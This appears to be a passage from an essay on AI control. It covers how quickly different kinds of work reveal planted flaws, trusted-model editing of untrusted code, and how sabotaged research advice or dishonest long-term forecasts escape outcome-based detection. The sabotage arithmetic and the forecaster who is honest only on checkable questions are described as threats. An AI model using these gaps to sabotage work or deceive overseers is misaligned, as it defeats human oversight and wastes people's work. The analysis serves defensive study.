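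The guarantee depends on knowing a regularity in the correct answers, and for most valuable work nobody knows one. For example, no rule exists for adding two X-rays together so that their diagnoses also add up. A looser form of the idea is more widely useful. Replacing the NSA's default numbers with random ones would have been one such defence. Greenblatt and his colleagues had a weaker, trusted model edit suspicious programs written by GPT-4 before anyone used them. Such an edit may destroy a planted flaw even if the editor does not recognise it, but it is not guaranteed to.

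### How soon the results expose a flaw

Kinds of work differ in how long a flaw can last and how plainly the results show it. The order below is rough, and a particular project can differ greatly from what its row describes.

| Kind of work | When a flaw can come to light | How clear the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof or counterexample | Within minutes or days | Conclusive, if the statement is right |
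| Software or machine with a visible job | At first use, or when a rare condition arises | Usually clear that something is wrong, less clear why |
| Experimental result | After months or years, if others repeat the work | Often ambiguous |
| Security of a system | When someone attacks it and the victim notices | Conclusive if a tester demonstrates an attack, otherwise absent |
| Research advice | After years | Weak, because nobody sees the rejected alternative |
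| Long-term forecast | After decades | Very weak for any single forecast |

Counterexamples require the least of the author's expertise to check. In July 2026, Alpöge used Anthropic's model Fable to refute the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about when certain functions can be reversed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* reports that he simply posted a formula. A checker only had to confirm that the function met the conjecture's condition and gave the same output for two different inputs, and didn't need to know how the model found it.

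Experiments are slower to check, and a failure to repeat one proves little about the author. The Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and reported the results in 2015. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repetitions did. If honest work fails to repeat that often, a forger can blame a failed repetition on the same causes.

Sabotage is harder to detect from outcomes when the advice is about research. Suppose 70% of well-chosen projects come to nothing, and a saboteur's choices raise this to 90%. One failure is then about 1.3 times as likely under sabotage (0.9/0.7), and ten failures in a row are about 12 times as likely. Those ten failures would raise a manager's suspicion of the adviser from 1% to only 11%, after perhaps ten years of wasted work.

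A single outcome can hardly prove a probability forecast wrong. Understanding AI reports that expert forecasters had put the chance of another Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, being solved by the end of 2026 at 10%. Even if one is solved by then, the forecasters may still have judged the evidence well, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. It takes roughly two dozen independent forecasts to distinguish someone whose "80%" predictions come true 60% of the time from someone whose figures are accurate. For questions about the next 30 years, that record arrives too late to be useful. A company could score the forecaster on short-term questions instead, but a dishonest forecaster would answer those honestly.

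### Where local superiority keeps its force

An author's extra knowledge helps least near the top of the table, even when the author knows far more than the reviewers. Claude's lead over the people who checked the Riemann proof was probably larger than any cryptographer's lead over four programmers, but it would not have helped Claude get a false proof accepted. This is more direct evidence against the sufficiency view than anything in the human experiments, because the reviewers did not need to become experts or catch the author in a lie.

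Expertise still matters in two ways. First, someone has to define a good result, and in cryptography this takes a cryptographer. A company can reduce this problem by requiring a standard method and comparing the module's output with that of an independent program, but it still has to know which standard to choose and what the comparison leaves out. Second, when results come late or failures look like bad luck, the company has little to go on except the author's reasoning, which it can't fully judge.

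With research advice, the company may have some protection for now. Most of the models that Baig and colleagues tested couldn't identify the better of two proposals, and a model that can't do that can't reliably recommend the worse one either. This protection would disappear as models' judgement improved, and the company would struggle to notice the change because it has no quick way to check research advice, even from an honest model.
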